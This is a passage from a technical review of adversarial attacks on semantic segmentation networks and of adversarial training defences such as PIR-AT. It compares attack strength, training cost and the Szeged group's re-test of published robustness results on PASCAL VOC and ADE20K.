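SEA's Jensen-Shannon and masked cross-entropy losses behave almost exactly like two members of this family, at least on this model. Jensen-Shannon also peaks at a probability of about a third, and in the re-run it left accuracies of 88.7%, 74.0% and 38.4% at the three radii, against 88.8%, 73.9% and 38.5% for $q = 0.5$. Masked cross-entropy left 89.2%, 73.8% and 31.5%, against 89.3%, 73.9% and 31.5% for $q = -1$.

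The finished attack, TsallisPGD, raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the run. It starts with confidently correct pixels and ends as plain cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues picked this schedule from six candidates on held-out images, then used it unchanged on seven models at three radii. The average ranks over those 21 cases, where 1 is the strongest of six attacks, were:

| Attack | Accuracy | mIoU |
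|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

The differences between attacks are often small, which their ranks don't show. On the PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, for example, TsallisPGD leaves 30.7% accuracy and masked cross-entropy leaves 31.5%.

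Matyasko and colleagues used SEA's method of choosing the worst result to combine several attacks with fixed values of $q$, but they did not run SEA itself or its balanced loss. At 12/255, this "best-of-q" ensemble left the PASCAL VOC model with 27.2% accuracy and 7.3% mIoU, compared with 28.1% and 5.5% under SEA. Across two models and three radii, accuracy under best-of-q is the same as under SEA or up to 0.9 points lower, while mIoU is lower under SEA in five of the six cases. SEA's lower mIoU is probably due to its balanced loss, since best-of-q has nothing aimed at rare classes.

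Two ensembles with different losses give nearly the same accuracy, which is decent evidence that SEA's figures are not far too high for these models. But both rely on APGD and the shrinking radius, and a different search might lower the accuracy further, as PAdam did on one of Halmosi and colleagues' models.

Croce and colleagues also tried a different kind of attack, ALMA prox (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2023), which looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a model mislabel 99% of an image's pixels. On 160 PASCAL VOC images, it did about as well as SEA against an undefended model but far worse against a PIR-AT model. At a perturbation size of 32/255, it failed to reach the 99% target on 77% of the images for the PIR-AT model, while APGD with masked cross-entropy reached it on all of them.

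### Defences that hide their gradients

All these attacks need useful gradients. A defence can add a step that makes the gradients vanish or turn to noise, and a gradient attack will then fail even though harmful perturbations still exist. A black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, could cover this case. SEA doesn't include one because Croce and colleagues considered designing an efficient black-box attack for segmentation a separate research problem.

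The gap matters most for defences that clean the image before it reaches the network, such as with an autoencoder or a Wiener filter. Croce and colleagues note that the designers of two such defences for segmentation tested them only with limited attacks, and that stronger tests had broken similar defences for classifiers. A high score under SEA would not prove that such a defence works.

As a partial check on their own models, they used transfer attacks, which create a perturbation on one model and apply it to another. If a transferred perturbation did more damage than a direct attack, bad gradients would probably be weakening the direct attack. On ADE20K, a PIR-AT model labels 69.1% of pixels correctly without an attack. At 12/255, perturbations made on an undefended model lowered this to 68.3%, those made on an adversarially trained model lowered it to 57.4%, and SEA, which attacks the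 model directly, lowered it to 8.9%.

This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because it covers one architecture and perturbations often transfer badly for reasons unrelated to hidden gradients. A black-box attack that repeatedly queries the target would be a harder test. Researchers have continued to work on black-box attacks for segmentation, for example in *FSPGD* (2025).

### Has testing changed?

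Later researchers have used parts of SEA. Halmosi and colleagues ran its older losses one at a time, and Matyasko and colleagues borrowed its selection method and attacked the robust models from Croce, Singh and Hein's paper. But some researchers still use short tests, even in large studies.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) presents two benchmarking tools, the first covering 76 segmentation models. This tool attacks the models with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 iterations and records the worst mIoU. The stated reason for stopping at 20 iterations is that this is enough to compare models. At 8/255 almost all the models failed completely, so a stronger attack would have changed little for those models. The paper's contact author, Shashank Agnihotri, also led the development of CosPGD.

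In the benchmark, Mask2Former, a transformer-based architecture, looked slightly more robust than the others under 20 iterations of PGD. In a follow-up with 40 iterations at 2/255, it kept only 0.35% mIoU on ADE20K, while a SegFormer model kept 3.8%. The paper concludes that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust.

An appendix to *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* quotes SEA's result for the PIR-AT model, 34.6% mIoU at 8/255, but labels it as 100 iterations, when SEA uses 300 for each loss. Another row gives the same model 79.47% mIoU and 48.60% accuracy under SegPGD with APGD. That mIoU is higher than the model's 75.20% on clean images, so the mIoU and accuracy figures were almost certainly swapped.

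The more serious problem is that the same table lists DDC-AT at 23.04% mIoU under 10 iterations of CosPGD. A reader who compares this with the other defence's 34.6% would think the two are about 12 points apart, but SEA reduces DDC-AT's mIoU to zero.

New defences can have the same weakness. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes EroSeg-AT, which trains on attacks that start with correctly labelled but uncertain pixels and spread to more confident ones. The confidence threshold passes 0.99 by the fourth iteration, after which the loss must be close to masked cross-entropy with extra weight on foreground objects. Song and colleagues do not cite the SEA paper.

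They tested the defence at 8/255 with the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), an older method from classification, and with 10 and 20 iterations of PGD. Their best DeepLabV3 model on PASCAL VOC kept 39.88% mIoU after 10 iterations and 26.59% after 20. Doubling the number of iterations therefore lowered its mIoU by 13 points, much more than its 0.6-point lead over the next-best defence after 20 iterations.

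## How PIR-AT trains robust models, and what the models protect

Segmentation training normally starts with an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the backbone and a decoder with random weights. PIR-AT uses an adversarially trained classifier instead, and the segmentation training is also adversarial.

### The recipe

Most of the robust classifiers came from an earlier project by the same three researchers. Robust classifiers lose some accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. The ordinary version of ConvNeXt-T, the "tiny" member of a family of convolutional networks, classifies 80.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, but none under attack at 4/255. The robust version classifies 72.7% correctly without an attack and 49.5% with one.

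During segmentation training, Croce and colleagues attack every image with 2 or 5 steps of PGD. They use a radius of 4/255, which is usual for robust ImageNet classifiers. The step size is 0.01, or about 2.5/255, so two steps are enough to reach the full radius.

The training loss is plain cross-entropy, which works badly for attacks. Croce and colleagues also tried training with SEA's losses, but this brought no improvement. They had expected this, because a network in training has most to learn from clearly misclassified pixels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives those pixels almost no weight, which is why it works well for attacks, and masked cross-entropy would ignore them altogether.

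This argument applies to the loss that updates the weights. A better loss could still help create the training attacks, but Gu and colleagues gained less than a point when they used SegPGD for this instead of plain PGD.

### What the robust start gains

The clearest evidence for PIR-AT is a set of six training runs on PASCAL VOC, all with a UPerNet decoder and a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Croce and colleagues varied the backbone's initial weights, the number of attack steps ($k$) and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). The table gives accuracy, then mIoU, with SEA as the attack. The cost column is $k+1$ times the number of epochs, divided by 50, so a value of 1 means 50 epochs of ordinary training.

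| Starting backbone | Steps | Epochs | Cost | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
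| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

With 2 steps and 50 epochs, whether the training works depends on the starting backbone. Training from an ordinary backbone produces a network that is effectively undefended. This surprised Croce and colleagues, since the same amount of training is enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. They suspect that segmentation needs more training because the attack problem is harder.

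With 5 steps, starting from an ordinary backbone does produce a robust model, but starting from a robust one adds 6 points of mIoU at both radii. Training from the ordinary backbone for 300 epochs closes this gap. So the robust backbone mainly shortens training, by a factor of six with either number of steps.

The 2-step model with a robust initialization matches the 5-step model with an ordinary one at a radius of 4/255, and training it takes half the compute. At 8/255, however, its accuracy is 15 points lower than the 5-step model's.

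The saving on ADE20K is fourfold. All the models below used 5-step training. Segmenter is a transformer-based architecture with a ViT-S backbone.

| Model | Starting backbone | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet + ConvNeXt-T | Ordinary | 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |
| UPerNet + ConvNeXt-T | Robust | 32 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
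| UPerNet + ConvNeXt-T | Robust | 128 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| Segmenter + ViT-S | Ordinary | 128 | 67.7 / 26.8 | 49.0 / 11.1 | 25.1 / 3.1 |
| Segmenter + ViT-S | Robust | 32 | 68.1 / 26.0 | 55.5 / 14.2 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
| Segmenter + ViT-S | Robust | 128 | 69.1 / 28.7 | 55.3 / 14.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |

Both architectures are more robust after 32 epochs of training from a robust backbone than after 128 epochs from an ordinary one, though their mIoU on clean images is about a point lower. Extending training from the robust backbone to 128 epochs doesn't improve accuracy under attack, but it raises UPerNet's mIoU by 6.5 points on clean images and 3.5 at 4/255, so the extra training probably helps mainly the rarer classes.

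Robust backbones also help in object detection. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), posted a month before the first version of the PIR-AT paper, found that adversarially pre-trained backbones are essential for making detectors more robust.

### The cost that the comparison leaves out

The sixfold and fourfold savings do not include training the robust backbone, which takes far more computation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and PASCAL VOC has 8,498. The robust ConvNeXt-T was trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs of 2-step training, or about 1.15 billion passes of an image through the network. The 5-step PIR-AT run on PASCAL VOC needs about 2.5 million passes. The ImageNet images are smaller, but training the backbone still involved processing about a hundred times as many pixels.

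Croce and colleagues answer that they downloaded the backbones, so they used no extra compute, and that comparisons of ordinary segmentation models also leave out pre-training. This argument is fair for anyone who uses an architecture with a published robust classifier. Anyone with a new architecture would have to train the classifier first, which would take far more compute than they would save on one PASCAL VOC model.

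A backbone that takes less compute to pre-train may be enough. For a larger PASCAL VOC model, with ConvNeXt-S, Croce and colleagues used a classifier that had only 50 epochs of 2-step training. The finished model had 71.0% accuracy and 36.4% mIoU at 8/255, about the same as the ConvNeXt-T model, though the larger network may have made up for the shorter pre-training.

### Clean performance and architecture

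On PASCAL VOC, PIR-AT lowers clean mIoU only slightly, from 77.2% for an undefended network of the same design to 75.2% for the 5-step model. (One table in the paper gives 75.9%, which is the 2-step model's figure.) On ADE20K, clean mIoU falls from 41.1% to 31.7%, a loss of nearly a quarter. Training with 2 steps instead of 5 keeps it at 34.7%, but mIoU under attacks of size 8/255 is then only 1.9%.

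The choice of network matters more than the choice of start. Croce and colleagues also trained a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the older design that Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues had used. With a robust start and 5 steps, it reached 11.2% mIoU at 8/255, while UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T reached 34.6% from a robust start and 28.2% even from an ordinary one. The backbone is probably part of the reason, as the robust ResNet-50 classifies only 35.0% of ImageNet images correctly under attack. But the two models also differ in decoder and optimiser, so the comparison does not isolate the backbone's effect.

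This complicates the comparison with earlier defences. The paper compares the ConvNeXt-T model's 34.6% with the 17.0% that Gu and colleagues reported for SegPGD-AT. On the PSPNet design that SegPGD-AT used, PIR-AT scores 11.2%, which is lower than 17.0%. The SegPGD-AT figure came from a much weaker attack, but Gu and colleagues had also trained their network at 8/255, twice PIR-AT's radius. A fair comparison required attacking both kinds of model in the same way.

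### The re-test from Szeged

Levente Halmosi, Bálint Mohos and Márk Jelasity, of the University of Szeged in Hungary, did this in a paper at the same conference. They suspected that the robustness of published segmentation models was an illusion, because many of the models performed almost as well on clean images as undefended networks, whereas robust image classifiers are usually less accurate on clean images than undefended ones.

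Halmosi and colleagues attacked 22 adversarially trained models at a radius of 8/255 with ten attacks and kept the most successful result for each image. Four attacks came from the 2023 version of SEA. Two were their own, built on the PAdam optimiser. One of these maximises cross-entropy, and the other makes the class scores as dissimilar as possible from the correct answer. The remaining four attacks search for the smallest perturbation that does a given amount of damage, and Halmosi and colleagues scaled that perturbation down wherever it exceeded the radius.

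Two of the models were PIR-AT models from Croce and colleagues, with ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S backbones. The DDC-AT networks and some networks with ordinary adversarial training came from Xu and colleagues. Halmosi and colleagues trained the SegPGD-AT models themselves, using Gu and colleagues' code.

The table gives results on PASCAL VOC, first without an attack and then under the worst of the ten attacks. All the models except the last two are PSPNets. "Half" means that half of each training batch was clean, and "all" means that every training image was attacked.

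| Model | Accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.85 / 0.00 | 68.87 / 0.00 | 70.70 / 0.00 |
| DDC-AT (half) | 91.42 / 0.00 | 67.53 / 0.00 | 69.32 / 0.00 |
| PGD training (half) | 91.23 / 0.51 | 66.73 / 0.06 | 68.46 / 0.12 |
| SegPGD-AT (half) | 88.19 / 0.19 | 51.59 / 0.02 | 55.76 / 0.05 |
| PGD training (all) | 79.26 / 39.25 | 24.31 / 5.37 | 37.01 / 11.35 |
| SegPGD-AT (all) | 79.12 / 46.15 | 23.27 / 5.88 | 36.10 / 13.31 |
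| PIR-AT, ConvNeXt-T | 92.75 / 71.84 | 72.09 / 32.79 | 74.07 / 13.20 |
| PIR-AT, ConvNeXt-S | 93.10 / 70.57 | 73.53 / 32.66 | 75.11 / 12.89 |

### Half-clean batches

Every model trained on batches that were half clean images scored about zero under attack, on both datasets tested and by all three measures. These models resist only perturbations below about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for an undefended network.

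The two SegPGD-AT rows come close to a controlled experiment, because Halmosi and colleagues trained both networks with the same settings and changed only the share of attacked images. Raising that share from half to all increased accuracy under attack from 0.19% to 46.15%. The choice between PGD and SegPGD as the training attack made much less difference. Halmosi and colleagues did not test shares between half and all, and they do not explain why clean images lower accuracy under attack so much. Training on a mix of clean and attacked images may still be in use, since Song and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe adversarial training as minimising the loss on both.

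The result is a little less conclusive for SegPGD-AT than for DDC-AT. The retrained network scores 51.59% mIoU on clean images, about 23 points below the 74.45% that Gu and colleagues reported for theirs. Halmosi and colleagues attribute such gaps to evaluation, because the earlier papers averaged predictions over overlapping tiles and mirrored images. They write that they can reproduce the published values by doing the same. But DDC-AT's score differs by only about 8 points between the two evaluation procedures, so the retrained SegPGD-AT may not be a close copy of the original.

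Attacking every training image gives these PSPNets some robustness but lowers their pooled mIoU on clean PASCAL VOC images from 68.87% to about 24%. Their accuracy is also misleadingly high, because 74% of the pixels in the validation set are background. A program that labelled every pixel "background" would have 74% accuracy under any attack, and a pooled mIoU of 3.5%. Halmosi and colleagues found that the SegPGD-AT network trained only on attacked images labelled 38.46% of foreground pixels correctly without an attack and 9.06% with one.

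Attacking every training image need not lower clean accuracy this much. Croce and colleagues also did so when they trained a ConvNeXt-T model from an ordinary backbone, and its clean mIoU fell by only 4 points, to 73.1%. Their PSPNet, which started from a robust backbone, kept a clean mIoU of 68.9%. The Szeged networks were trained at 8/255 instead of 4/255, which probably explains much of their loss, and their backbones were neither robust nor modern.

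### How the PIR-AT models did

The PIR-AT models clearly had the highest accuracy and pooled mIoU in the test, even at twice the radius they had trained for. The ConvNeXt-T model kept 71.84% accuracy and 32.79% pooled mIoU, close to the 71.7% and 34.6% that Croce and colleagues had measured with SEA. The two groups prepared the images differently, so small differences mean little, but the ten attacks exposed hardly any weakness that SEA's three did not. On this model, one of the four older SEA losses was the most damaging attack for 87% of the images.

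Foreground accuracy is also much higher than for the PSPNets. The ConvNeXt-T model labels 53% of foreground pixels correctly under attack, down from 86% without one, so it is robust on objects as well as background.

Halmosi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even these models are not significantly robust. Their main reason is that the ConvNeXt-T model's image-wise mIoU falls from 74.07% to 13.20%, which is no better than that of the fully attacked SegPGD-AT network.

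### Small objects

The argument is that PIR-AT models protect large objects at the expense of small ones, which barely affects accuracy or pooled mIoU. If a bird fills 1% of an image's pixels and the rest is background, an attack that erases only the bird from the prediction leaves accuracy at 99%. The IoU is 0.99 for background and 0 for bird, so the image's mIoU is 0.495. The pooled score barely changes, because a single close-up of another bird can contain fifty times as many bird pixels.

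Halmosi and colleagues give two kinds of evidence for this size bias. Under attack, the PIR-AT models have a much higher pooled mIoU than image-wise mIoU, while the PSPNets trained on attacked images show the opposite. In the predicted labels for two bird photographs, the attack deletes the small birds completely but leaves much of the large one.

A bias of this kind would matter in practice, since a distant pedestrian is also a small object, but it can't explain the whole fall to 13.20%. The two weakest of the ten attacks hardly affect the ConvNeXt-T model's accuracy (92.37%, down from 92.75%) or pooled mIoU (69%, down from 72%), yet its image-wise mIoU drops to 20.02%. Erasing objects could not cause this drop, because an image with one kind of object still scores about 0.5 after its object is erased. For the average to be 0.20, a typical image would need to contain about five classes and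 lose all but the background. But the model still labels 84% of foreground pixels correctly under these attacks.

Stray labels are a more likely cause. Suppose a model labels the bird and the background almost perfectly but assigns six single pixels to six other classes, each of which then has an IoU of zero. If the score averages over every class that appears in either the prediction or the true labels, mIoU drops from 1 to about 0.25, although the result would look correct. Halmosi and colleagues do not discuss the drop, and their formula does not specify how to treat classes that are absent from an image, so this explanation is a guess.

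PIR-AT may not cause this pattern. An undefended network with the same ConvNeXt-T design also has a lower image-wise mIoU than pooled mIoU under one of these weak attacks, 9.27% against 16.96%. For the undefended PSPNet, the image-wise score is higher, 11.61% against 4.61%. The bird photographs show that small objects can disappear from the segmentation while large ones remain, but the fall from 74% to 13% probably exaggerates how often this happens. Halmosi and colleagues also measured it only at 8/255, and the PIR-AT models may protect small objects better at 4/255, the radius they were trained for.
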